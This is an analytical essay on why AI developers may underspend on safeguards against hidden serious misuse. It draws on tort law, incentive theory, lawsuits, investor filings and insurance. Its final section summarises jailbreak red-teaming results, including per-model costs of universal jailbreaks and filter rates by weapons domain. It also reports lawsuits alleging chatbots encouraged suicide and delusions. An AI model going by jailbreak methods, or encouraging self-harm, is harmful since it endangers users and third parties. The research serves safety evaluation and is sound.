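*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, points out that scholars had used the same terms for injurers who cannot pay and injurers who are not caught, and it recommends keeping these problems apart. The distinction matters for AI misuse. A large developer could afford to compensate most victims of extortion, but investigators rarely connect it to the crime. If its model helped someone cause a catastrophe, investigators would probably work much harder to identify the model, but the developer might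 be unable to pay.

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a possible disaster that would do $500 billion of harm. Even if investigators were certain to trace it, the developer would bear only 1% of the harm and would spend $4.6 million less on safeguards than the ideal. It could have even less incentive to fund measures that limit the harm from a disaster. Reducing the harm to $400 billion would save society $100 billion, but it would save the developer nothing because it would be bankrupt either way.

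Multiplied damages reach this limit sooner. A $1 billion harm with a multiplier of 24 would lead to a $24 billion judgment, but the same developer could pay only $5 billion, so the effective multiplier would be five. With a 4.2% chance of being held liable, the developer would pay an average of 21% of the harm.

Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where injurers pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Taking enough care then removes the liability completely instead of making it slightly less likely. In the spending model, if the law requires the ideal spending, a developer that complies pays ln(H) and owes no damages. A developer that breaks the rule expects to pay at least ln(qH) + 1 in total, so complying is cheaper when q is above 1/e, or about 37%.

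So a developer that expected to pay for 40% of the harm would spend the full $6.9 million on preventing serious misuse. One that expected to pay for 4.2% would not, because its cheapest non-compliant choice would cost only $4.7 million. A negligence rule can make up for a moderate lack of tracing but not for a severe one. Courts would also have to know the ideal level of care.

Liability insurance doesn't automatically solve the problem. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that other people would otherwise have borne. Shavell shows that such people may rationally buy none. Compulsory insurance would make them pay for the full risk, but it encourages care only if insurers can see how careful each customer is. If insurers can't, a fully insured firm has less to lose from an accident and may take even less care than before.

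### When only one task is measured

The spending model has separate budgets for preventing visible failures and serious misuse. In practice the same engineers may work on both, so pressure to fix one can affect work on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) provides the standard theory of such situations.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics worry that teachers will neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things that tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right even if the tests are accurate, because pay affects how people divide their effort as well as how hard they work.

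Suppose that an employer can measure basic skills perfectly but cannot measure higher-order thinking at all, and that teachers would teach some of both anyway. The best reward for a little more effort on basic skills is:

reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on higher-order thinking. C₁₂ measures how much harder it becomes to teach one when the teacher does more of the other. C₂₂ measures how quickly extra effort on higher-order thinking gets harder. When B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 2, a C₁₂/C₂₂ ratio of 0.3 means the tasks compete, and the best reward is 0.4 instead of 1. A ratio of −0.3 means work on one task makes the other easier, and the best reward is 1.6.

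Everyone can see a new screenshot of a visible failure and check whether the developer's fix worked, but nobody can count the extortionists who quietly continued. Suppose the developer has a fixed safeguards budget of $3.6 million and initially divides it as in the spending model. If embarrassment then raises q for visible failures from 0.9 to 5, the developer moves money until an extra dollar would save it the same amount whether spent on visible failures or serious misuse. Spending on visible failures rises from $2.2 million to $3.1 million, and spending on serious misuse falls from $1.4 million to $0.6 million. The remaining serious harm rises from $238 million to $561 million.

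The effect reverses if work on visible failures also prevents serious misuse. Suppose a dollar spent on visible failures is half as effective against serious misuse as a dollar aimed directly at it. A developer that spent $3.9 million on avoiding embarrassment, and nothing else, would reduce serious harm from $1,000 million to $141 million. If the developer instead treated the problems separately and felt no special embarrassment, $238 million of serious harm would remain. Spending that looked excessive for visible failures alone would then be useful against serious misuse.

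Which case applies depends on the safeguard. Training a model to resist many kinds of jailbreak could frustrate both jokers and extortionists, but blocking the wording of one viral jailbreak mostly stops jokers. Looking for patterns in months of account activity may catch an extortionist but does almost nothing to stop a joker from posting a screenshot.

The theory fits decisions inside a company better than it fits the market as a whole. Executives can choose how to reward their staff, and a safety team whose bonuses depended on the number of public jailbreaks would have a reason to neglect hidden ones. Executives can't control how the public reacts to a screenshot of a jailbreak, so they can't weaken that reaction to protect other safety work. But they can assign public jailbreaks and hidden misuse to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should group easily measured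 tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, with strong incentives only in the first. A separate team for investigating misuse, with its own budget, would follow this advice.

### When safer models sell for more

Market pressure can also come from customers who want a safer product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. For example, travel agencies might use the provider's AI in their customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay more for a safer model or do some safety training itself.

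The game has four stages. The provider decides how much to invest in safety and then negotiates a fee with each business. Each business decides how much to add to that safety investment, and finally the businesses compete for customers. A business's cost per unit of output is:

cost = a + b / N^β

Here a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents at the starting level of safety, and N is the effective amount of safety training, measured in data. The exponent β describes how quickly more training reduces accidents. Tsoy chose this form to match how machine-learning errors usually shrink with more data.

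Competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits, because a business with fewer accidents takes sales from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because its work makes all the businesses safer but it gets only part of the benefit through its fees. In one version, with subscription fees and businesses that also invest for themselves, a provider that captures half the benefit may do only a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's profits. The businesses would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately.

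Tsoy assumes that the provider bears no direct cost from accidents, whether through lawsuits or damage to its reputation. That fits the Chevrolet and DPD stories, where the public mostly mocked the company whose name was on the chatbot, but not the case of a developer that runs its own chatbot. In an extension of the model where the provider is liable, merely transferring existing liability from the businesses to the provider changes only the fees. Adding new liability makes safety more valuable to the provider, but it also reduces everyone's profits and so their ability to invest.

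A provider can profit from safety when its customers will pay for it, as a travel agency will for a model that causes fewer accidents. This doesn't work with determined attackers. An extortionist would pay extra for a model that refuses less, and her victims aren't the provider's customers, so they can't negotiate a fee with it for safeguards. If nobody traces the harm, it adds no costs for anyone in the supply chain, and the provider has no safety benefit to charge for.

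Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lower-impact errors that more training data can steadily reduce, so the model doesn't support predictions about biological weapons, for example. It contributes to the argument mainly by showing that a developer may invest too little even in preventing failures that customers can see and will pay to avoid.

In another of Tsoy's extensions, safeguards can also increase harm, which the spending model assumes cannot happen. Safer AI costs businesses less to use, so they use more of it. If each use also carries some risk that training cannot remove, more use means more accidents. Counting the harm to consumers can then reduce the ideal amount of safety spending, but only when much of the risk is unavoidable.

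### The assumptions that carry the result

The conclusion that developers underspend on serious misuse doesn't depend on using the curve e^(−x). With Tsoy's curve and β equal to 1, safety investment is proportional to the square root of the fraction of harm that a company bears. A company that bore 0.42% of the harm would invest about 6% of the ideal amount, compared with 21% in the spending model.

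The developer would still spend too little if safeguards worked less well against skilled attackers than against jokers. If each extra million dollars removed only 39% of the remaining serious harm instead of 63%, the developer would still spend about $1.5 million, but the ideal amount would rise to $12.4 million, making the shortfall larger. This holds only while extra spending keeps reducing harm. If no amount of spending could stop skilled attackers, the ideal would be to spend nothing on them.

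A more damaging possibility is that blocked attackers move to another developer's model. Suppose that nine out of ten do, and cause just as much harm there. Each dollar of harm that the first developer prevents on its own service then saves society only ten cents, and its ideal spending falls from $6.9 million to $4.6 million. That is still more than three times the $1.4 million it actually spends. The ideal would fall to that level only if more than 99% of blocked attackers succeeded elsewhere. If every developer strengthened its safeguards at once, attackers would have fewer places to go and each developer's spending would achieve more.

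The model also assumes that developers care only about average losses. But one traced disaster could cost a company far more than many small embarrassments, and managers may pay extra to avoid even a small chance of ruin. That would raise spending on preventing serious misuse, particularly the kinds that investigators would be likely to trace. It would raise spending on preventing ordinary extortion much less, because each traced case costs the company little.

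The assumption that matters most is that the developer ignores harm it doesn't pay for. The teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example teach some higher-order thinking without being rewarded for it, and people who work on AI safeguards may likewise want to prevent crimes that nobody will ever trace to their employer. If a developer weighted a dollar of harm to strangers even a tenth as heavily as a dollar of its own money, it would spend about $4.6 million on serious misuse instead of $1.4 million. A little concern for other people could therefore raise spending more than all the market feedback in the example, but only evidence on what developers spend can show how much concern they have. Even a concerned developer would need some estimate of the total harm, because its own losses reflect less than half a percent of it.

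## What courts, investors and insurers can act on

In the spending model, a developer that paid for more than about 21% of the traced harm would spend more on serious misuse than on visible failures. How much developers pay depends on what victims can prove, what investors notice and what insurers charge for.

### What a victim has to prove

Suppose the extortionist has taken $1 million from an engineering firm, and the firm wants the chatbot's developer to repay the money. In the United States, the firm would probably sue for negligence. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes negligence as the only form of tort liability (civil liability for injuries) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The firm would have to prove four things.

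| What the victim must show | If nobody knows the model | If somebody has named the model |
|---|---|---|
| Duty: the developer owed the victim reasonable care | The victim has nobody to sue | Doubtful if the victim lost only money |
| Breach: the developer took less care than it should have | The victim can't examine anyone's safeguards | Most of the evidence is inside the company |
| Cause: proper care would have prevented the harm | The victim can't connect the harm to any developer's choices | The attacker might have succeeded anyway |
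| Unbroken chain: the attacker's crime doesn't cancel the developer's responsibility | The question never comes up | Easier if this crime was the danger the developer should have guarded against |

A firm that doesn't know which model an attacker used can't begin a lawsuit against the model's developer. A plaintiff's best tool against a large company is the power to demand its internal documents, but plaintiffs normally get that power only after they have sued somebody.

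Some scholars, including Gabriel Weil, want strict liability for advanced AI. An extorted firm suing a developer would then no longer have to prove breach of duty, but it would still have to show whose model the extortionist used.

Even a victim firm that knew which model the attacker used could lose a negligence claim, because a court might find that the developer owed it no duty of care. Negligence law generally covers physical injury, but it covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches a novice to code well enough to steal from people online. If the money came from a bank customer's account, the rule on financial loss might complicate the claim. A claim for a ransom payment could face the same objection. If an extortionist shut down a hospital's computers and a patient was injured as a result, the patient would have a stronger case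 than the hospital would for its financial losses.

Courts also protect sellers of ordinary, useful things. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers have a driving licence. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argued in 2024 that liability should attach only to products built for particular customer needs, not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse, but leaves open how far their liability should go.

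To prove breach, the engineering firm would need to show which safeguards a reasonable developer would have had. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model plainly malfunctions, such as by encouraging a user to commit suicide, courts should let a jury infer negligence from the model's behaviour alone. This would help the firm little, because the extortionist split her work into ordinary-looking requests and the model's answers looked ordinary too.

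To prove causation, the firm must also show that the developer's carelessness, and not merely its model, led to the loss. If the developer skipped a safety test, the firm would have to show that the test would have prompted a change that stopped the extortionist. Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many claims, because nobody can trace causes through a model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain chose not to turn back for a crew member last seen more than five hours earlier. The court awarded full damages, although nobody could prove that a search would have saved the man.

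Judges might be as generous to the engineering firm, but everyone in the 1962 case knew which captain had failed to turn back. The relaxed rules help plaintiffs show how a known defendant caused the harm. Plaintiffs must still show which defendant was responsible, apart from rare exceptions such as when courts divide liability among manufacturers by market share.

Some invented odds show what these obstacles could mean for the spending model. Suppose that a victim who knows the model has a 60% chance of winning on duty, then a 50% chance on breach and a 60% chance on cause, and that the attacker's crime is no obstacle:

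0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18

The developer would then pay for 18% of traced harm, just under the 21% threshold. With 4.2% of harm traced, it would pay for about 0.76% of all harm from serious misuse, and would spend $2.0 million on preventing misuse and $2.2 million on preventing visible failures. Many victims would never sue, which would lower the 18%, while a few large punitive damages awards would raise it. So developers could avoid most of the cost even if victims knew which model had helped the attacker and judges were fairly sympathetic to them.

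Lawsuits also harm companies' reputations, and Ramakrishnan cites empirical research in which this harm deterred companies more effectively than the monetary cost. Negligence suits are especially likely to cause such harm because the plaintiff has to look for embarrassing decisions inside the company and describe them in public. A developer's losses might therefore exceed 18% of the traced harm, even if it won most of its cases.

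The rules of proof can also benefit developers who leave victims less evidence. Without provider logs, a victim will often struggle to show that an attacker used a particular open-weight model. Ramakrishnan points out that the causation requirement therefore favours publishing a model's files, the riskier kind of release. Negligence law, unlike strict liability, partly offsets this because a court might find the release itself careless.

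A developer that investigates how criminals use its model can present the work as proof of care, but a plaintiff can use the same documents to show that the company knew about the danger, which could expose it to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have long faced the same dilemma, and some scholars think it has discouraged them from testing their products.

### When chat records name the model

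On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, and the fireworks and fuel inside exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Within a week, police searched his devices and announced that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack.

The police quickly established which model Livelsberger had used, without having to study code comments or typing speed, but not that a safeguard had failed or that the model's answers had made any difference. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had provided information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity.

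Families have used chat records to sue developers. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI companion chatbots, over her teenage son's suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let the case proceed, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their teenage son's suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch a model one day before a Google product. In its formal answer in November, OpenAI said that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps, and that Adam had already been mentally ill. That month, plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI on a single day. In December, First County Bank, acting for the estate of a woman killed by her son, sued over conversations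 in which ChatGPT allegedly supported his delusion that she was conspiring against him.

In the cases Ramakrishnan examined, every developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that its model's behaviour had been impossible to predict or prevent. Good safeguards are therefore useful evidence for the defence, which gives developers a reason to invest in safeguards against the kinds of harm that reach court.

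These conversations were as private as the extortionist's but still led to lawsuits, so privacy alone evidently doesn't protect a developer. A dead teenager's parents and a company robbed by an extortionist both have reason to sue, but the parents can usually find the chats on the teenager's phone, while the company doesn't have the extortionist's chat records.

The early lawsuits fit this explanation. Of the 12 that Ramakrishnan lists as examples, none was brought by the victim of a cyberattack. Eleven concern chatbot conversations that allegedly harmed users or people close to them. In the twelfth, Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexualised images that Grok had made of her.

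Courts therefore probably reach careless offenders more often than careful ones. In the earlier example, investigators traced 40 of the 500 harms caused by careless attackers and two of the 500 caused by careful ones. If victims in both groups were equally likely to sue and win, careless attackers would account for 95% of successful claims. Even if each careful attack did five times as much damage, careless attackers would still account for 80% of the money awarded.

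Careful attackers can still be caught. Police who arrest a suspect can ask a court to order the developer to hand over the account's records, even if the suspect has wiped every device. This works only if the police think to ask and the suspect used an account they can identify. Stolen access keys, resellers and privately run open-weight models make an identifiable account less likely, and a skilled attacker has more reason to use them than someone in a mental health crisis does.

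### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States have to disclose risks that could hurt their shareholders, but not risks that could hurt only the public, so their filings give a rough picture of which AI harms they expect to pay for.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared the risks companies disclosed with AI incidents that had occurred. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. AI models sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types, and people checked samples of the results. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after.

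In half of those 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. Filings covered 67% of system failures, which include false answers, crashes and security flaws. They covered only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed no risk of that type.

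Companies that list many risks would match some incidents by luck, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents. With random matching, companies would have disclosed 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms in advance. They actually disclosed 62% and 1%. This is what one would expect if companies disclose harms that someone can make them pay for, such as car crashes, but not harms that nobody in particular can sue over, such as a weaker press.

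The results for malicious use give less support to the argument about hidden misuse. Cyberattacks and weapons were among the best-disclosed types of risk, whereas filings should seldom mention attackers' use of AI if it cost companies nothing. Companies failed to disclose 30% to 42% of incidents in each of the best-disclosed types, with fraud the highest at 42%. Only disinformation and surveillance fitted the argument well, with 97% of incidents undisclosed. Disclosure of the risk of AI-related cyberattacks or weapons rose from one company in the sample at the end of 2022 to 45% of companies by the third quarter of 2026.

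A company that warns investors about AI-assisted hacking may be worried that criminals will attack its own network, rather than use its model to attack somebody else. Allmendinger and colleagues match incidents and filings by type of risk, so either kind of warning could count as disclosure.

The sample also leaves out most malicious use. It makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 matched ones, or about 150 cases. Of the 3,828 malicious incidents, 1,706 have no company on record as the AI's provider or deployer. The good disclosure rates thus describe a small group of incidents in which somebody had already identified a listed company. The study covers only companies that file with the American securities regulator, so it excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

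The 1,706 incidents support premise 2 more directly than anything in the filings. They are public, and the databases' editors thought them worth recording, but investors have no company to hold responsible. Many probably involve faked voices and videos, as in the Westfield high school case.

Disclosing a type of risk also doesn't show that any particular incident hurt the company. The sample contains 972 cases of a company disclosing a type of AI risk for the first time. Only 6% came within a year after the company had an incident of that type. Most came in 2023 or later, when many companies were adding warnings about AI after ChatGPT's release. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents.

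Meta's experience in April 2026 is typical. Hackers got its AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, then took over accounts including that of the former Obama White House. In its January filing, Meta had already warned about prompt injection and errors by AI agents. After the hack, it revised its warnings about this type of risk but did not acknowledge that such an attack had happened.

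General warnings may even reduce the pressure investors put on companies. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk, perhaps because investors had allowed for it. If so, a developer that lists every imaginable misuse in its annual report could face less pressure when one occurs, whether the failure is visible or hidden.

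### Share prices after cyberattacks

Economists usually measure investors' reactions with event studies, which compare a company's share price around an event with what the price would probably have done otherwise:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Researchers estimate a and b from the company's earlier share prices. If a is 0 and b is 1, a 3% fall in the company's shares on a day when the market fell 1% is an abnormal return of −2%.

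In *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) applied the method to cyber incidents at 119 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average abnormal return over three days around the news was about −0.89%, a loss that looked highly significant in ordinary statistical tests. But those tests overstate the strength of the evidence, because cyber incidents make share prices more erratic and the prices of similar companies tend to move together. After correcting for both problems, Celeny and colleagues found no significant effect overall.

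The study found that data breaches cost companies 1.3% of their value on average, and incidents at healthcare companies cost 5.21%. It found no evidence that ransomware significantly affected share prices, even though ransomware is among the most disruptive crimes a company can suffer.

Other studies have found larger effects. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, studied 776 attacks on American companies over the same years. The companies lost an average of $309 million in market value on the day of the news, and about twice that over three days. Losses were greater when influential outlets such as CNN or the *Financial Times* covered the attack. This supports the idea that losses depend on publicity as well as damage, although large outlets also tend to cover the worst attacks.

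In *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, Block (2025) looked at 54 filings that reported serious cyber incidents under a 2023 rule. Share prices fell by an average of 3.07% between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by an average of 7.49%, while shares in larger companies rose by 0.43%. Block did not adjust these figures for the wider market, and the sample is small. Still, the difference by company size is relevant to Google and Microsoft, which are worth far more than $2 billion.

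All of these studies measure the company that was hacked. When an extortionist uses a chatbot to rob a listed retailer, the data include the retailer's shares but not the chatbot developer's, so the studies can't show whether investors punish developers for misuse.

Investors' reactions to hacked companies offer a rough comparison. A hacked company is easy to identify, and it has to pay for repairs, loses business and angers customers. If even the average reaction to a hacked company is uncertain, investors are unlikely to react strongly against a developer that only supplied one of the attacker's tools. A developer that sells itself as unusually safe could be an exception, because news of the misuse would contradict the reason some customers chose it.

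Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. This suggests that investors care when a company's own AI service visibly fails, but it doesn't show how they respond when a criminal uses a service that is working normally.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger average abnormal loss, 21.04%, but its sample was only five American companies. One company that collapsed for unrelated reasons could account for most of that average, so the figure deserves almost no weight.

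Even a better study might miss a cost large enough to matter. If a report of misuse lowered the share price of a $1 trillion developer by 0.01%, the loss would be $100 million, far more than most extortionists take. But large companies' share prices often move by 1% in a day for no clear reason, so no event study of a few dozen cases could detect the effect. The lack of a measurable reaction therefore doesn't prove that developers pay less than 21% of traced harm.

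But the developer's managers couldn't detect such a loss either. They might fear it in general and warn investors about reputational harm, as Anthropic did, but they couldn't tell from the share price which safeguard would have prevented the loss. They get much clearer information from a screenshot that journalists are calling about.

### What insurers would need to know

An insurer could watch a developer more closely than investors do. It could inspect safeguards before selling a policy, charge careful developers less and refuse to cover careless ones. But it needs some idea of how many claims to expect before it can set a price.

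Ramakrishnan thinks general-purpose models are hard to insure because people can misuse them in almost any field. The maker of a self-driving system, by contrast, can list most of the ways it might hurt somebody. American courts have treated difficulty getting insurance as a reason to limit liability. In 2012, the Supreme Court of California refused to hold a manufacturer responsible for other companies' products used with its own, and doubted that manufacturers could insure against such unknowable risks. Difficulty insuring a risk can therefore reduce a company's liability for it.

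Some insurers exclude AI-related losses from their coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general business policies that exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI. An insurer that excludes these losses has no reason to examine a company's safeguards, though the company may still be careful because it has to pay for the losses itself.

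Some specialist insurance requires an assessment of the AI product. Armilla, a Canadian company, assesses businesses' AI tools before offering cover in case they perform worse than expected. It began offering this cover with Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, tests AI agents against its own safety standard and sells insurance linked to the results. At least in this small market, the terms of insurance can depend on safeguards.

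These insurance policies are designed mainly for businesses that worry about mistakes made by the AI they use. If a chatbot promises customers a discount that doesn't exist, or an agent leaks a client's files, the resulting claim involves a known product and victim. An extortionist who hides their use of a chatbot produces no such claim against its developer. This insurance would therefore reward safeguards against visible failures more than safeguards against hidden crime.

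In the invented example, serious misuse does $1,000 million of harm a year and the developer expects to pay for 0.76% of it. A fair insurance premium, ignoring the insurer's own costs, would be $7.6 million. A safeguard that halved the harm would prevent $500 million of harm a year but reduce the premium by only $3.8 million. Even if the insurer knew exactly how well the safeguard worked, it would have no commercial reason to offer a bigger discount.

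The victims' insurers have a stronger interest in identifying the model the attacker used. Many companies carry cyber insurance, which may pay for a ransom or for rebuilding a network. An insurer that has paid a claim can often take over its customer's right to sue whoever was responsible. It also sees many attacks, and could notice that several customers had received ransom notes with the same peculiar structure. But it would be suing on the engineering firm's claim and would have to prove the same four points, so the pattern would help only if it identified the model.

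## Whether safeguards in fact favour visible failures

If developers spend mainly on preventing visible failures, their safeguards should be weakest against skilled people who work in private. Developers do not publish their safeguard budgets, so outsiders rely on indirect evidence. They can measure how much effort it takes to break a model's safeguards and how strictly its filters block requests. They can also see who is allowed to use the most capable models, and what sales or convenience a developer gives up for safety.

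None of this evidence measures spending directly. Safeguards may be hard to break because a company spent heavily on them or because it has a few very good engineers. A crude filter that blocks everything suspicious is cheaper to build than an accurate one, although it annoys more customers. A company may also limit access to a model because it lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone.

### The price of a jailbreak

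In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, published a leaderboard of how much it costs to break leading models' safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe how they tested flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

Timm and colleagues gathered 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. The software assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. They first tested each combination on eight harmful requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tested it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tested it on the full set of 72. They counted a combination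 as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any domain.

The random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tester's 500 combinations included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. None of the 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI also expressed the results in money. Roughly, an attacker's cost is:

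cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

A hypothetical attacker who pays two cents per attempt and makes 15 attempts with each of 100 combinations spends $30. FAR.AI's actual average costs were about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For Claude and GPT, the researchers could estimate only a minimum cost. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the share that would work is probably below 0.3%, because a share of 0.3% would produce 1,000 failures in a row only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000). FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the minimum at about $14,000, more than 200 times the cost for Grok.

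These prices assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which cost more but work better against strong safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team broke the safeguards of every leading model it tested, though developers' engineering had made this much harder. The leaderboard is therefore better evidence of how companies compare than of whether any of them is safe. The security company F5 (2026) published a similar ranking in August, with Claude Fable 5 as the most secure model and Grok 4.5 as the least.

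### Biology against cybercrime

The leaderboard is a good test of whether developers spend more on safeguards where someone has traced harm to AI. Miessler's list contains 289 AI-assisted cyberattacks, while no AI-assisted biological attack is known. Explosives fall in between, since police linked ChatGPT to the Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion. A developer that spent money only where someone had traced harm would protect against cyber misuse first and biological misuse last.

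The table shows Timm and colleagues' results. Its costs differ from the averages above because they assume an attacker who tries each combination briefly and thoroughly checks only the promising ones. The percentages are the share of harmful requests without a jailbreak that filters blocked before the model could answer.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
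| Biological | over $14,200; 82% | over $14,200; 99% | over $14,200; 100% | over $14,200; 90% |
| Cyber | $206; 0% | $581; 0% | over $14,200; 100% | over $14,200; 88% |
| Chemical | $102; 39% | $307; 1% | over $14,200; 100% | over $14,200; 1% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136; 6% | $393; 0% | over $14,200; 100% | over $14,200; 11% |
| Explosives | $164; 0% | $316; 0% | over $14,200; 100% | over $14,200; 8% |

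Biology, the domain with no traced attacks, is the only one in which all four companies' safeguards held. Google and xAI filtered most biological requests but no cyber requests. xAI had improved its biological safeguards very recently. The tester's combinations included ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5, although the new model was about as weak as the old one, or weaker, in the other four domains. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if companies had strengthened safeguards where attacks had been traced.

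Some of biology's lead may come from the grading. Timm and colleagues used automated graders, which, compared with human judgements, missed 33% of successful biological jailbreak attempts but only 11% of successful cyber ones. At those rates, a combination that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 60% in biology, below the 75% threshold, but about 80% in cyber, above it. The errors can't be that uniform, because the same graders found ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. The filter percentages also put biology ahead, and they don't depend on the graders.

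Commercial considerations may also explain part of the difference. In a November 2025 update to their report, Bengio and colleagues use coding to illustrate the conflict between safety and usefulness, because the skills that make a model valuable to programmers also help with cyberattacks. A cyber filter can interrupt anyone who writes software, whereas a biology filter inconveniences some biologists. FAR.AI picked requests with little or no legitimate use, so a perfect filter could have blocked them without affecting honest programmers. But real filters make mistakes, so a developer that expected equal losses from cyber and biological misuse might still choose a weaker cyber filter.

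That doesn't explain the results for nuclear and radiological weapons. Few customers need help with this topic and no AI-assisted attack is known, yet Google and xAI hardly filtered the topic. A better explanation is that developers filtered the topics where their own tests had alarmed them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened safeguards on new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. Nuclear weapons also require materials that no chatbot can supply, so a developer could reasonably worry about them less.

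Results for newer models are less favourable to biological safeguards. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from the security start-up Gray Swan, reports how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the rate was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. These figures suggest that Google has closed much of the gap in chemistry that FAR.AI found in July. They don't show that developers now protect chemistry better than biology, because the biological attempts may have been harder to resist.

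At these rates, an attacker who keeps trying is much more likely to succeed than someone who tries as a joke and may give up after two attempts. If ten attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 25% chance of at least one success in biology against GPT-6.2 Astra and 47% against Gemini 4 Neon.

### Plain requests and persistent attackers

FAR.AI tested how models respond when someone asks for something harmful without using a jailbreak, as a curious journalist might. It put 360 such requests to each model ten times. Claude Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so for one request, and Grok 4.5 did so for 15. FAR.AI did not test harmless embarrassments such as swearing, so its leaderboard doesn't allow a direct comparison between spending on visible failures and spending on serious misuse.

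Gemini looked about as safe as Claude to anyone who just asked, but it was far less safe against someone willing to spend $278. One would expect this gap from a company that worried mainly about what casual users might see. But a hobbyist can also afford $278 and could post the result, so Google would have had good reason to fix these weaknesses if it had greatly feared screenshots of jailbreaks. The gap fits a fear of harmful answers to direct requests better than a fear of jailbreaks, which agrees with the KU Leuven researchers' view that companies do not care about jailbreaking.

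The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark found that models' refusals were similarly uneven. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies extremists' use of technology, ran a pilot in 2026 with 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It graded nearly 2,500 responses, each to a single question without a jailbreak or follow-up. About a third of the responses gave a would-be terrorist meaningful help. Models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and running operations autonomously.

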